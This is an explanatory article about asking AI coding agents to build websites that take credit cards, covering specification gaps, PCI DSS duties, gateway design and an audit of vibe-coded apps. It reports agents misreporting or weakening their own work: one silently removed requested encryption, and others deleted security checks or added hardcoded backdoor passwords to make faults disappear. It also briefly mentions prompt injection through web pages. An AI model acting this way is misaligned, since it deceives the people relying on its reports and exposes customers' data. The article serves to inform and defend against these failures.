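# Vague instructions and insecure software: asking an AI to build a website that takes credit cards

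## A one-line request for a website that takes cards

A shop owner can type "build me a website where customers can pay by credit card" into a coding agent and get a working online shop. A coding agent, such as Claude Code, Codex or Cursor, is an AI system that writes, runs and revises software by itself from instructions in ordinary language. It picks a programming language, writes the pages, sets up a database and starts the site, then reads the error messages and fixes whatever failed. The owner opens the shop in a browser, puts a candle in the basket, pays with a test card and sees an order confirmation.

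Suppose the site also stores every card number in its own database, beside the customer's name and address. The owner neither requested nor forbade this. Anyone who copies that database can spend with the cards. The owner has also taken on much heavier duties under PCI DSS, the card industry's security standard for anyone who stores, processes or transmits card data, very likely without having heard of it. A payment gateway, an outside company that collects card details and charges the card for the merchant, would have kept the numbers off the site.

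The card-storing shop is an illustration, and a current agent may well avoid that mistake. In Amplifying's *What Fable Actually Chooses*, a study of the tools that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 picks when the request names none, the model chose the gateway Stripe in all 21 of its payment picks. But in the same study, the agent wrote its own login system because the outside service needed an account and keys that only the human could create. A payment gateway needs an account too. Choosing a gateway also settles only one of the questions that the owner's sentence leaves open.

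### What the owner has settled, and what the agent must decide

The owner has asked for a website where customers can buy things and pay by card, which implies a product list, prices and a basket. These are all functional requirements, meaning things the software must do for its users. The request contains no security requirements, which are things the software must prevent, such as one customer reading another's orders.

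The specification is everything the person asking has stated about what the software must and must not do. Here it is one sentence long. Where the software needs a requirement that the request does not state, there is a specification gap, and the agent decides the matter. For the card shop the gaps include these:

- Where do card numbers go: to a gateway, or into the shop's own database?
- Who can see an order? The customer and the staff, presumably, but perhaps also anyone who changes the order number in the web address.
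- What does the site write to its logs, the running record that programmers use to trace faults? Card numbers and passwords can end up there by accident.
- How does the site establish that a customer has paid?
- Who installs updates when, a year from now, somebody finds a flaw in one of the ready-made components the agent used?

The question about updates is easy to overlook because it concerns what happens after the site is built. A merchant who rents a shop from an online platform leaves most of this maintenance to the platform's staff, but on a custom-built site nobody does it unless the merchant arranges it. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned more broadly that a move away from rented software could bring new security risks to organizations that fail to adapt, according to The Record's *Vibe coding could reshape SaaS industry and add security risks*.

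*Vibe Code Bench* (2026), a test in which AI models build whole web applications, gives the models a fuller request that closes several of the payment gaps. Customers must enter their cards only on a page that Stripe hosts, and the application must never send raw card numbers to Stripe. The application must check each payment with Stripe from the server, the computer that runs the site, and must never fulfil an order based on data from the customer's browser. Customers control their own browsers and can make them send false confirmation of a payment. Without this check, a shop that uses a reputable gateway and stores no card numbers can still ship goods to people who have not paid.

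To write those instructions, the shop owner would need to know how card payments go wrong. Not knowing this is the main obstacle, more than any technical vocabulary. OWASP's *Requirements in practice*, part of a software security non-profit's developer guide, accepts security requirements in everyday language and gives "Identify the user of the application at all times" as a sufficient example. "Customers must only be able to see their own orders" would do equally well, and anyone who thought of that requirement could write it.

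No request specifies everything. *The Specification Spectrum*, an essay from Imperial College London's computing department, points out that programmers have always built on other people's code after reading a short description of it, trusting many unwritten assumptions for the rest. With a coding agent, the machine has to guess what the human wants. The essay argues that a full formal specification of a real application is often longer and harder to write than the program. So leaving gaps is normal, and most of them are harmless. If the agent picks the wrong color for a button, the owner can see it and ask for another, but a wrong guess about who may open an order page can stay in place for years.

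### Why the demonstration works either way

How long it stays depends on how the owner judges the result. In vibe coding, a person describes what the software should do, a coding agent builds it, and the person reads little or none of the code. Andrej Karpathy, an experienced programmer, coined the term in February 2025 for a way of working in which you "forget that the code even exists". *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (Jha et al., 2026) applies it to any development in which natural language is the main interface, however closely a human reviews the code. Martin Fowler, in *Vibe Coding* (2026), prefers to keep it for people who do not look at the code, and uses "agentic programming" for professionals who let agents write everything but still review it. Fowler's distinction is more useful here because a professional can choose whether to review the code,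 while a shop owner who cannot program would not understand it.

That leaves the owner to judge the site by its behavior. *Vibe Coding in Software Development* (2026) describes the strict form of the practice as one in which the person accepts or rejects the output mainly by watching what it does. This works fairly well for functional requirements. If the agent forgets the payment button, the owner will notice within a minute, or the first customer will complain.

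The owner may not notice when a security requirement is missing. For example, the agent might build a page that shows order 1041 to anyone who opens the address ending in 1041, without checking who is asking. The page lacks access control, the checks that decide who may see or do what. When the owner places a test order and follows the link, they see the right candle at the right price, just as they would on a correctly built site. The flaw appears only when somebody changes 1041 to 1042 and sees a stranger's name and address, which the owner has no reason to try.

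In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder called the prevention of all unauthorized use "a negative kind of requirement", which is hard to prove because one must show that every possible threat has been anticipated. One completed purchase shows that a shop can sell something, but even a thousand don't show that nobody can steal its order list. Mistakes that open an improper way in "will not be noticed during normal use", they wrote, because normal use doesn't usually include trying the improper ways. They also warned that the intruder may be an otherwise legitimate user, which here might be a paying customer who tries changing the web addresses.

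A safe design can look worse in a demo than an unsafe one. Connecting a payment gateway means opening an account and copying keys before the first test payment goes through, and a site that checks permissions will sometimes turn away the wrong person. A card form that writes straight to a database works immediately. An owner who compares the two by trying them out might well pick the unsafe one.

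Fowler advises using vibe coding only for disposable software whose few users understand and accept the risks. A public shop is very different because its customers haven't accepted those risks, yet their card numbers and addresses are at stake.

### The comparison with a human contractor

People have long given one-line requests to human web developers, and many of the resulting shops are reasonably safe, partly because of the developers' professional habits. In its code of ethics, the ACM (2018), a professional society for computing, calls on practitioners to follow generally accepted best practices, learn and respect the rules that apply to their work, report signs of risk and be honest about the limits of their competence. A developer with those habits who read "pay by credit card" would ask which payment gateway the shop has an account with, and the owner would learn from the question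 that gateways exist.

If a contractor's careless work leads to the theft of card numbers, the website's owner may also have a claim against the contractor, depending on the contract and the country. OWASP advises clients to include security requirements in their agreements with suppliers, and a client who hires a person can at least try to negotiate such a clause.

The position is different with a coding product such as Lovable, which builds and hosts applications from descriptions in ordinary language. Lovable's *Terms of Service* (2026) make the user "solely responsible" for reviewing and validating what the AI produces, and the company supplies that output "as is", with no guarantee that it is secure. The terms also forbid users to put payment card data through the service unless their plan or a separate written agreement allows it. A user who does so anyway must cover claims against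 the company that arise from submitting the data. If the imagined shop ran on Lovable and stored its customers' card details, the owner would probably be in breach of contract as well as exposed to thieves, because of a design decision the owner never saw.

Still, the comparison makes human contractors look better than they are. In *If you want, I can store the encrypted password*, Naiakshina and colleagues (2019) studied password storage among freelance developers they had hired to work on a made-up social network. Many left out secure storage unless the task asked for it, and some left it out even then. In *Developers Not Immune to Sloppy Password Practices*, Naiakshina said of the results, "Developers are only implementing security if explicitly requested to". The ACM's code binds ACM members, and a freelancer need not be one. A liability claim against an uninsured freelancer in another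 country may be worth very little.

The agent usually knows the relevant security advice, but the owner has to think to ask for it. An agent that picks Stripe every time has evidently absorbed the standard advice on card payments, and it will probably give a sound answer if the owner asks whether a shop should store card numbers. In Forrester's *Secure Vibe Coding*, an account of building an application with Cursor, the author complains of having to prompt the agent before it would run a security review.

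A coding agent also serves far more people than a freelancer does, many of them with similar requests, and Lovable's terms warn that users who submit similar prompts may receive similar or identical output. One bad default can therefore end up in a very large number of shops, while a careless freelancer endangers only a handful of clients. If the agent's developer corrects that default, every shop it builds afterwards improves, which advice to individual freelancers could not achieve.

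### Omitted, unsafe and ignored requirements

So far, the owner has said nothing about security, which may or may not be a fault. An unsafe site can also result from a bad instruction, or from a good one that the agent does not follow.

A one-line request for a card shop is vague because of what it leaves out. Privacy International's *Bad Vibes*, a set of trials with AI coding tools, gives real examples of such omissions from an app for recording medication and health data. The login worked, but the agent stored passwords without a salt, a piece of random data that makes stolen password records much harder to crack, and gave administrators access to users' aggregated data by default. Someone describing a medication diary would be unlikely to think of mentioning password storage or administrator access.

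An unsafe instruction might be "save customers' card numbers so that they don't have to type them again". Sparing customers the retyping is sensible, and big online shops do it every day, but it is dangerous for the shop to store the numbers itself. A payment gateway can keep the card and give the shop a payment token, a stand-in for the card number that is of little use outside the merchant's gateway account. The customer notices no difference. An agent that follows the instruction literally will build the dangerous version. More detail in the request would not help, because the instruction already specifies the wrong method, so somebody has to object or at least propose the token.

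Sometimes the owner gives the right instruction and the AI ignores it. Privacy International's experienced developer asked an agent to add end-to-end encryption, which lets only sender and recipient read a message, to a messaging program. The agent invented its own scheme. When the developer told it to follow the standard for that kind of messaging, it chose a protocol that had been obsolete since 2024. As the developer raised further problems, the agent began removing the encryption altogether without saying so, and the program still appeared to work. Only an inspection by someone who understood the code could have revealed that the software did not meet the stated requirement.

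A request that includes "and make it secure" falls between these cases. The owner has asked for security without saying what the site must prevent or for whom. If the agent then encrypts the card numbers and keeps them in the shop's database, it has arguably obeyed, but the shop now holds data it never needed.

Attacks on coding tools are a different problem. An attacker may hide instructions in a web page that the agent reads. Models also sometimes recommend software packages that do not exist, and attackers publish malicious packages under those names, as Forrester describes. In such cases, a hostile outsider interferes while the software is being built. Even without that interference, an honest owner and a working agent can produce a card shop that stores card numbers, which a thief can steal later.

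## Deciding where card data goes: own database or payment gateway

The card data a thief can steal from a shop depends on which computers the card number passes through and which of them keep a copy. Suppose a customer buys a $20 candle and types a card number, expiry date and security code into the checkout form. An AI agent can build the site to send those details to the shop's own database or to a payment gateway, and the customer will see much the same page either way.

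### When the number goes through the shop's own server

In the first design, the payment form is part of the shop's own website. When the customer presses "Pay", the browser sends the card details to the shop's server, almost certainly over an encrypted connection, so someone eavesdropping on the wifi can't read them. But the encryption ends at the server, where the shop's program receives the card number and security code as plain text.

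The server's logs may be the first place card data is stored. An AI agent debugging a failed order can set the server to log every incoming request in full, and can easily leave that setting on afterwards. A thief who obtains such a log can read the card number, expiry date and security code, which are enough to buy things at many other shops.

A database can't charge a card, so even this shop needs an outside company to collect the money, and the program passes the card details on to that company. In a cruder version, the site only saves the details, and the owner types them into a card terminal in the evening. Until then, the database also holds the security codes.

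A thief who copies the database of saved cards gets the cards of every customer since the shop opened. Hackread's *Misconfigured Server Run by Hackers Leaks 345,000 Stolen Credit Cards* reports that working cards sell for $7 to $18 each on criminal markets. It describes card thieves who set up a server with Cursor and accidentally exposed the cards they had stolen.

Encrypting the saved card numbers helps if a thief gets the database without the key that decrypts them. But the shop's program needs that key whenever it charges a saved card, and the easiest place to put it is a settings file on the same server, where anyone who breaks in gets both the key and the database.

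If the hosting company backs up the database every night, and the owner later realizes that storing card numbers was a mistake and deletes them, the older backups still contain them. A thief who finds one of those backups gets the card numbers, most of which will still work.

### When a gateway collects it

In the second design, the shop's server records the order, then tells the payment gateway how much to charge and which order the payment is for. The customer's browser either moves to a page on the gateway's site or stays on the shop's checkout page, which shows the gateway's form in a frame. A frame is part of a web page that displays content from another site, and browsers stop the surrounding page from reading what the customer types in it. In both cases, the browser sends the card details directly to the gateway, so a thief who reads the shop's log can see which order someone started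 to pay for, but not the card details.

After charging the card, the gateway notifies the shop's server and, if the customer wants to save the card, supplies a payment token. The shop's database then holds a name, an address, an order, perhaps the last four digits of the card, and any token. A leak would still be bad for the customer, since fraudsters can use names and addresses, but the thief couldn't use the token to pay at another shop.

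A thief can still charge a stolen token, but only with the shop's secret key, a long password that the shop's server sends with its requests to the gateway. A backup of the database alone shouldn't contain that key, but a backup of the whole server might. A thief with both the key and the tokens can make charges and refunds in the shop's name. The owner can stop this within minutes by cancelling the key, whereas after a theft of actual card numbers, the customers' banks have to replace the cards.

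A site can use a gateway and store no card numbers but still handle them, if the shop's form sends the number to the shop's own server, which forwards it to the gateway. PCI Proxy, a company that sells card-data storage, lists this as one way merchants accidentally take on the full duties of PCI DSS. Another is when support staff paste card numbers into customer records because they have no other way to log a refund request. So if an owner asks where the card numbers go and the agent replies that the site uses Stripe, the owner still needs to ask whether the numbers ever reach the shop's server.

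### What PCI DSS asks of each design

The rules come from the PCI Security Standards Council, which the big card companies founded. The current version is 4.0.1. The council invited comments on it in the summer of 2026, and its *Request for Comments (RFC) Instructions* (2026) include a question about whether particular requirements need to change because of AI. For now, the same rules apply whether a person or an agent wrote the shop's website.

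The PCI Security Standards Council's *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (2024) is strictest about the security code. A merchant may not keep it once the bank has approved or declined the payment, even in encrypted form. The owner who saves codes until the evening may not be allowed to do so either. The standard requires strong encryption for any code stored before the bank's decision, and it leaves the card brands and the merchants' banks to decide whether a merchant may store one at all.

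Banks use a card's security code as evidence that the person paying has the card. The PCI Security Standards Council explains in an FAQ, *why is storage of sensitive authentication data (SAD) after authorization not permitted*, that storing codes is dangerous even in a database without card numbers. Criminals can use a customer's email address to match a code stolen from one merchant with a card number stolen from another. Storing the code with a payment token is also wrong, because using the two together misleads the bank into thinking that the customer has just supplied the code. Shops don't need to store it, since the council notes that saved-card and recurring payments work without it.

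The standard does allow a merchant to keep card numbers, on conditions:

- The merchant must have a documented business or legal reason, set a time limit and check at least every three months that expired numbers are really gone.
- Stored numbers must be unreadable everywhere, including in backups and troubleshooting logs. Encryption is one way to achieve this, and permanently removing some of the digits is another.
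- As few people as possible may have access to the encryption keys, and the keys must exist in as few places as possible.
- Staff screens may show only the digits that identify the bank and the last four, except to people whose work requires more.

Encrypting the server's whole disk does not satisfy the second condition by itself. A running server unlocks its disk automatically, so an intruder who gets in through the website can read the card numbers as easily as the shop's own program can. This matters to an owner who relies on the agent's account of its work, because "the database is encrypted at rest" often means only that the disk is encrypted. The council's guidance also says "if you don't need it, don't store it!", which a candle shop could adopt as its entire policy on card data.

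Small merchants can often report on their own compliance by filling in a questionnaire, and the path of the card number decides which one. The PCI Security Standards Council's *Self-Assessment Questionnaire Instructions and Guidelines* (2025) give these counts for online shops:

| How the shop takes the card | Questionnaire | Requirements |
|---|---|---|
| A compliant provider runs the whole web page and the merchant has no access to it | SAQ A | 14 |
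| The shop sends the customer to the gateway's page, or shows the gateway's form in a frame | SAQ A | 27 |
| The shop's site creates the card form or supplies scripts that help to build it, but the browser sends the details straight to the gateway | SAQ A-EP | 139 |
| Any other method, including a form that sends card details to the shop's server | SAQ D | All of PCI DSS |

TrustedSec's *The Hidden Trap in the PCI DSS SAQ A Changes* counts as many as 234 controls in the full list. Not all of them will apply to every shop, but the owner would have to review each one and explain any that don't apply.

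An agent can easily raise the owner's obligations from 27 to 139 without noticing. If it builds its own card fields to match the shop's design and sends the contents directly to the gateway, the card number stays off the server, which seems to be what the owner wanted. But the obligations increase because the shop now controls the page where customers type their numbers. An identical-looking page with the gateway's fields in a frame would have qualified for the short questionnaire. The PCI Security Standards Council's *Self-Assessment Questionnaire A and Attestation of Compliance* (2025) requires every element of the payment form to come directly from a gateway that complies with PCI DSS, and the merchant must have confirmed that compliance.

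### Who stays responsible, and who should store cards

Under PCI DSS, a merchant who hands card payments to a gateway is still responsible for making sure the gateway protects the data. The card brands and the bank that receives the shop's card payments decide whether the shop must prove its compliance, so the owner should ask the bank.

In its principles for AI in payment systems, the PCI Security Standards Council states that using AI removes no requirement of any applicable standard, and that AI systems cannot take on responsibility. It advises that a human should always oversee software from creation to deployment, and warns that a system trained to write software may not have been trained to write secure software. The principles are guidance, apart from the duty to comply with existing standards. They suit a company with programmers better than they suit the candle shop, where the owner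 who presses "Publish" is the human overseeing the process but cannot tell whether customers are entering card details in the payment gateway's frame or in a form that the agent wrote.

Some firms have good reason to store card numbers. Payment gateways have to, and the banks that issue cards may also keep security codes where they have a documented need. A booking agency may have to pass a guest's card details on to a hotel, and a large retailer may want to send payments through several gateways without tying its customers' saved cards to one of them. For these firms, meeting the full set of requirements is part of the business, and they can employ people to do it.

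A small shop can rely on payment tokens for both saved cards and monthly subscriptions. If an agent proposes storing the card numbers instead, it should be able to name a need that tokens can't meet, and it is hard to think of one for a shop that sells candles.

### What a gateway leaves open

A gateway charges whatever amount the shop's software gives it. If the checkout page sends the price from the customer's browser, a customer can change $20 to 20 cents. The gateway then charges 20 cents and correctly reports that the payment succeeded. The shop has lost no card data, and its records show a paid order. To prevent this, the browser should send only the product and quantity, and the server should look up the price itself.

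The shop can also treat an unpaid order as paid. Vanson (2026), in *AI-Generated Stripe Checkout*, describes an app that Lovable built in 20 minutes from a request without technical instructions. The checkout worked smoothly, but Vanson counted five problems in its 50 lines of code, two of them serious. The code that techfordev reproduces signals a completed purchase when the payment form opens. If the app upgrades the customer's account on that signal, anyone can get a free month by opening the form and closing it without paying.

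The remedy is to wait for the gateway's server to notify the shop's server. The shop's server also has to check that the notification is genuine, because anyone who discovers the web address where it receives notifications can send a false notice that order 1042 is paid. Stripe, for instance, signs its notifications so that the shop's server can detect forgeries, but the agent has to write the code that verifies the signature.

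#### Scripts on the checkout page

Online shops often load scripts (small programs) from other companies for advertising, customer chat or visitor statistics. A malicious script on the checkout page can't read the gateway's frame, but it can cover the frame with a copy that sends the card number to a thief. It can also change the button that takes customers to the gateway's page, so that they land on an imitation.

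The card industry has had trouble deciding how much to require of small merchants here. In January 2025 the council removed two detailed requirements from the short questionnaire, on managing the scripts on payment pages and on detecting tampering. *SAQ A eligibility*, a guide the gateway Adyen provides for its merchants, attributes the removal to industry feedback and the complexity of the controls. The council instead required merchants to confirm that their site is not susceptible to script attacks, which is a lot to ask of a small shop.

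The council later narrowed the condition to shops that embed the gateway's form, in another FAQ, *How does an e-commerce merchant meet the SAQ A eligibility criteria*. These shops can either use techniques such as those in the two removed requirements or get the gateway's confirmation that its form, installed according to instructions, protects the page from script attacks. Shops that send customers to the gateway's own page are exempt. The council confirms in *Do ASV scans in SAQ A apply to merchants with webpages* that both kinds of shop still need an approved company to scan their pages for vulnerabilities, because an attacker who takes over the shop's page can interfere with the payment either way.

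Sending customers to the gateway's page is therefore the better default for an owner who can't read code. It looks a little less polished than a form on the shop's own site, but the owner has less to confirm and the agent has fewer chances to make a mistake.

#### Secret keys in public places

Stripe issues two kinds of key. The publishable key can safely appear in the code the shop sends to visitors' browsers, because it permits only a few limited operations. The secret key gives wide control over the account and must stay on the server. To a newcomer, both look like long strings of letters and digits.

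A site may work perfectly even if an agent has put the secret key in the browser's code. Penetrify, which sells automated security tests, describes finding a Stripe secret key in a file that a site sent to every visitor. The site had 1,500 registered users and had taken over $40,000, and the key had been there for the four months since launch. The story also advertises Penetrify's product, but developers have reported the same kind of mistake in their own projects. *Security post-mortem & suggestion*, a post on Google's forum for AI developers, describes how an agent's work exposed a key in public code without a warning. The key was for Google's Gemini model, not for payments, and strangers used it to run up about $6,700 in charges.

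The owner will probably have to handle the secret key at least once. In Stripe's *Lowering the barrier to first charge*, a presenter has the coding platform Replit connect an online shop to Stripe, then explains that the remaining step is to create an account and paste in the keys. The council's AI principles advise against trusting AI systems with high-impact secrets, such as access tokens for other systems. Most hosting platforms have a protected settings page for secret keys, which is a better place for them than a chat message to the agent. A test key is enough while the site is under construction.

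### Refunds and delayed payments nobody decided on

A shop can avoid all of these mistakes and still mishandle its money. In August 2026 David Benchi, who reviews payment software for Stripe's larger customers, described this problem in Stripe's *Reading the signals*. The article is about integrations, the code that connects a business to its gateway, especially those built by agents. Benchi has seen many that run without errors and pass their tests but do things with the money that the business never chose. They lack what Benchi calls "business intent", the decisions about what should happen to the money and what must never happen to it.

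One of the examples could easily occur in the candle shop. The customer's bank approves the payment and sets the money aside. The customer's browser is then supposed to send the shop a request to create the order, but the customer closes the tab first. The gateway now holds money for an order that doesn't exist. All the software ran as written, so the error log is empty, and the owner learns of the problem only when the customer complains about paying for nothing. Benchi's solution is to create the order first, mark it as pending, and attach its number to the payment. The shop then collects the money only after confirming the order.

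A card payment succeeds or fails within seconds, but with some other methods the result arrives a day or two later. Benchi describes integrations that treat the payment process as finished when the customer returns to the shop's website, never process the later message that the money has arrived, and end up refunding valid payments.

Another business appeared to be getting only 43% of its payments approved, when the true rate was above 90%. Its software kept resubmitting cards that could not succeed on a second attempt, such as expired ones, and each attempt counted as a new refusal. In another case, payments stalled because the bank required customers to confirm their identity and the site never showed them that step. In Benchi's last example, marketplace sellers' accounts were restricted because nobody had set up the software to watch for the gateway's warnings.

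These are a consultant's cases, and Benchi doesn't say how common they are or how many came from agents rather than human programmers. Stripe also earns money by helping businesses with such problems. But the explanation is convincing because it doesn't depend on the agent being bad at programming. A better model can point out that the shop must choose whether to ship before a bank transfer clears, but the owner has to decide how much risk to accept.

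*I vibe coded a SaaS* describes a gap of this kind, which the builder found by chance. After a free trial had run out, the builder went through the upgrade process again and Stripe offered another seven days free. Any customer could have repeated this indefinitely, because the instructions sent to Stripe did not limit each customer to one free trial. The builder then added a check for earlier subscriptions.

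Benchi spends the first fifteen minutes of an integration review on the business, before looking at any code. Later the developer has to explain why particular settings have the values they do, and Benchi treats "that is just how it was generated" as a sign that nobody made the decision. Benchi recommends writing each decision down where the next programmer or agent will find it, and having a second agent test every new version against those rules. Stating the rules takes no programming knowledge, so a shop owner could put one such as "Never hold a customer's money without an order" in the original request.

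### What agents choose today

In Stripe's 2026 *Developer keynote*, Michelle Bu, who leads the company's work on developer experience, showed what happened when she asked Claude Code to add invoices and subscriptions to the website of an invented business. The agent recommended Stripe, but it suggested a part of Stripe's system that the company had deprecated in 2019 and chose a card form that does not support the other payment methods many European customers prefer. It did not ask who the customers were or how the business worked.

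Bu added that agents "consistently default" to PaymentIntents, an older way of connecting to Stripe that she called unnecessarily complex. A newer one handles tax, pricing and the sequence of payment steps for the merchant. She blamed outdated training data, perhaps including old documentation and forum posts. Stripe has built a benchmark of common integration tasks to track such errors. When a colleague repeated the request with the agent connected to Stripe's tools and guidance, it asked where the customers were and recommended Stripe's ready-made checkout.

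Stripe has a commercial interest in moving customers to its newer products, and one staged demonstration doesn't establish a rate. But Stripe based its remark about PaymentIntents on its own data, and the remark is consistent with Benchi's cases, several of which involve PaymentIntents stuck in a state that the shop's code didn't handle. When the shop's own code has to manage more steps, the agent makes more decisions on the owner's behalf. This doesn't mean that the agents stored card numbers, since with PaymentIntents the card details can still go straight from the customer's browser to Stripe.

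Studies of which tools agents pick come closest to measuring where card numbers go. For *What Claude Code Actually Chooses*, Ong and Vikati (2026) gave Claude Code 2,430 open-ended prompts that named no tools, using three models and four types of project. Amplifying's *Payments Tools* reports that Claude Code chose Stripe in 91.4% of the 70 usable answers about payments. In the other six, it wrote its own payment code, but only to mock up a payment screen for a project that ran entirely in the browser. According to Amplifying's *Stripe*, no other gateway was the first choice in any answer, though PayPal and two smaller companies appeared as alternatives. Stripe's share rose to 100% with Claude Fable 5, as the first section noted.

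That preference seems to be an exception to the same agents' growing use of custom code. In Amplifying's study of Fable, custom code was the most common choice across all categories, at 21.4% of picks, about twice its share two model generations earlier. The preference isn't unique to Claude. OpenSourceMalware's *Security anti patterns caused by AI coding tools* reports that Lovable, Codex, Cursor and others all choose roughly the same components, including Stripe, when someone asks for an online subscription business.

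Nobody appears to have measured how often agents store card numbers. Amplifying recorded which tool the agent picked, and its results suggest that card storage is unlikely in most cases. They don't rule it out, because an agent can pick Stripe and still log the card number or route it through the shop's server. To measure the rate, researchers would have to give agents one-line requests like the shop owner's, make test purchases on the finished sites, and then search each database, log and backup for the test card's number.

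Such a study should include owners who don't yet have a gateway account. In Bu's demonstration, the card form was an empty rectangle until she supplied keys, and an owner who sees that may well ask the agent to make the form work immediately. Stripe has since given agents a command that creates a test account without credentials, so an agent can now show a working payment without taking the card number itself.

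## How coding agents fill in what the request leaves out

In April 2026, researchers at the news site Cybernews found an unprotected server holding about 345,000 stolen payment cards. It belonged to Jerry's Store, a service that tells criminals whether stolen cards still work. Its operators, the card thieves mentioned in the previous section, had left their Cursor chat history readable, so Cybernews could see what they had asked for.

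The operators of Jerry's Store had asked Cursor for a statistics dashboard with totals and charts. *Carding service Jerry's Store leak exposes 345,000 stolen payment cards* (Paganini, 2026) quotes the Cybernews report, which says Cursor "created an unauthenticated open web directory to serve the webpage", meaning a folder that anyone could open without logging in. This exposed card numbers, names, addresses and security codes along with the charts. Hackread also received the findings from Cybernews, so both accounts rest on one investigation. Cursor had not replied when Hackread published.

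The request didn't say who may see the dashboard or what else the server should make available with it. Thieves have every reason to keep others from getting what they stole, so they very probably didn't want what the agent chose. A shop owner who asks for "a page where I can see this week's sales" leaves out the same two details.

### An audit of 200 live applications

One leak doesn't show how often agents make such choices. In *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications*, Deng, Fan and Meng (2026) looked for security flaws in software that people had already put online. They released the study in June 2026 and have since revised it.

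The researchers began with 74,800 projects on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, that carried traces of Claude Code or Lovable. Removing tutorials, trivial projects and poorly documented ones left 38,078. They then kept only projects in which an AI had made the first version, at least 90% of all changes and at least 90% of the lines of code. That left 9,041 applications, of which 8,695 were web applications. Of the web applications, 984 were online, and the researchers picked 200 of those at random.

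Two coding agents each audited every application twice, using a different set of security instructions each time. The audits produced 11,150 reports, many of them duplicates, which the researchers merged into 2,125 suspected flaws. Another agent traced each suspected flaw through the code and tried a harmless attack on the live site, which reduced the number to 1,287. Finally, two of the researchers examined each remaining case by hand and counted it only if both judged that an attacker could exploit it, which left 1,186 vulnerabilities.

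Of the 200 applications, 182 (91%) had at least one vulnerability, and the median among those was six. About two-thirds of the flaws were rated high or critical in severity. Broken access control was the largest group, with 339 flaws in 64% of the applications. About three-quarters of these were in code that runs on the server, which an owner cannot inspect by clicking around the finished site. The smallest applications had only about two flaws each, but more per thousand lines of code than the large ones, so being simple doesn't make a candle shop's site safe.

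The audit has no comparison group of websites written by people, so it can't show that agents do worse. It includes OWASP's figure for broken access control, under 4% of applications, with a warning against direct comparison because OWASP collected its data differently. The sample also consists entirely of public code made with two tools, and businesses that keep their code private may take more or less care. An application that an agent wrote almost entirely isn't always vibe-coded in Fowler's sense, since a professional may have read every line.

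The count looks fairly reliable. Two outside researchers examined 20 of the applications without seeing the audit reports and found nothing that the audits had missed. Claude Code was one of the auditors and had also built many of the applications, which could have biased the results, but a second agent and two humans checked its work.

### Eight ways the flaws got in

Deng and colleagues also tried to establish how each flaw arose, and sorted the 1,186 cases into eight failure modes.

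| Failure mode | Flaws | An example from the audit |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden security rules | 658 | The agent copied text from an outside service into a web page without disabling any code hidden in it, so an attacker could run a program in a visitor's browser. |
| Demo-oriented design | 174 | The agent kept users' access keys in the browser, "encrypted" with an encoding that anyone can reverse, and noted that this was for a demo. |
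| Incomplete change propagation | 110 | The agent added a key check to a new part of the server and left 11 older entry points without one. |
| Function-fix side effects | 100 | To get around a login error, the agent added a second way in, with a fixed password written into the code. |
| User-dependent security | 72 | The agent saved database backups in the project folder and left the user to keep them out of the public code. The user published them. |
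| Forgotten obligations | 50 | The agent left itself a note to add the password check later and never did, so an email address was enough to log in. |
| Hallucination | 13 | The agent called an encryption function that does not exist, and the program carried on without encrypting anything. |
| Insecure instructions | 9 | The project's instructions told the agent to disguise a secret key with a Caesar cipher, which merely shifts each character, and publish it with the code. The agent did so. |

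The researchers worked from the code, its change history and the programmers' comments. These usually don't record what a user typed into a chat, which is why, as the researchers acknowledge, they found only nine insecure instructions. Some of the 658 cases in the largest category probably belong elsewhere for the same reason, since a missing permission check looks identical in the code whether the user never mentioned permissions or the agent ignored a clear instruction. Two of the researchers labelled the cases separately and mostly agreed, but both relied on the same incomplete record.

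### The same failures in the card shop

#### Rules that the request didn't mention

A hidden security rule is something the user didn't state but that any safe version of a feature needs. Cases involving such rules make up 55.5% of the total.

Suppose the owner asks the agent to let staff refund orders, and the agent adds a "Refund" button that only staff can see. When someone clicks the button, the browser sends a request to the shop's server. A customer who works out what that request looks like can send it without the button. If the server doesn't check who sent it, it will refund the money through the gateway. The owner might test this by logging in as a customer, see no button and conclude that refunds are safe.

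Another hidden rule is that the shop must treat gift messages strictly as text. Otherwise, a customer can type a small program into the message box, and it will run in the owner's browser when the owner opens the order. The program can do whatever the owner can do on the site, such as download the customer list. The gateway still protects the card numbers, but it has no control over the order page.

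Both rules are well known, and an agent could probably explain them if the owner asked. They apply to every page that shows customers' text and every request that changes an order, so omitting one rule can produce many flaws. This helps explain the category's size.

#### Pretend versions that go live

In demo-oriented design, the agent builds a stand-in that only looks like a protection or a payment. As described earlier, some agents wrote their own payment code to mock up a payment screen. If an owner without a gateway account asks to see the checkout working, the agent might build a page that accepts any card number and marks the order as paid. The page might also save the card number so that the confirmation page can show the last four digits.

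That may be a sensible response to a request for a demonstration, as long as nobody enters a real card number. It becomes a problem when the owner likes the result and presses "Publish". A human developer would normally treat the prototype and the shop as two separate jobs, but here the owner never asked for the second one. The shop then sends its first customers candles without being able to charge them, and keeps their card numbers in a database.

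Deng and colleagues rated 79% of these flaws high or critical, compared with 58% of those from hidden rules. The difference makes sense because the faked part is often the login, the encryption or the permission check itself.

#### Repairs that remove a protection

A safe site can also become unsafe when the owner reports a fault. Suppose a shop correctly checks the signature on each notification from the payment gateway, but somebody has pasted the wrong value into the settings. The check then rejects genuine notifications, and orders that customers have paid for stay marked as unpaid. The owner writes, "Paid orders are showing as unpaid, please fix."

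The right fix is to ask the owner for the correct value. Deleting the signature check is quicker and needs nothing from the owner. After that, the next test order is marked "paid", but so is any order for which a stranger sends a forged notification.

The audit attributes 100 flaws to fixes of this kind. The shop owner has seen the problem disappear and has no reason to look further. Even if an expert correctly approved the site a week earlier, the fix may have introduced a new flaw, so changes to payments and logins need checking after each repair.

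#### Steps left to the user

In 72 cases, the software was safe only if the user did something after the agent had finished. For example, the user had to keep a file of secret keys out of the public code, replace a default password or update an outdated component. An experienced developer does these things by habit, but the agent may tell the shop owner about them only in the last paragraph of a long message, or not at all.

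Sometimes the omitted step is a setting in the tool. Axios' *AI vibe-coding apps leak sensitive data* (2026) reports that the security firm Red Access found 380,000 publicly accessible items built with tools from Lovable, Base44, Replit and Netlify. Most were presumably meant to be public, but about 5,000 contained sensitive company data. Some of the tools made an application public unless the user changed its privacy setting. An owner who built a separate page to track sales and refunds could unknowingly publish the shop's order list this way. Search engines had already indexed many of the applications Red Access found.

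### The Lovable databases that anyone could read

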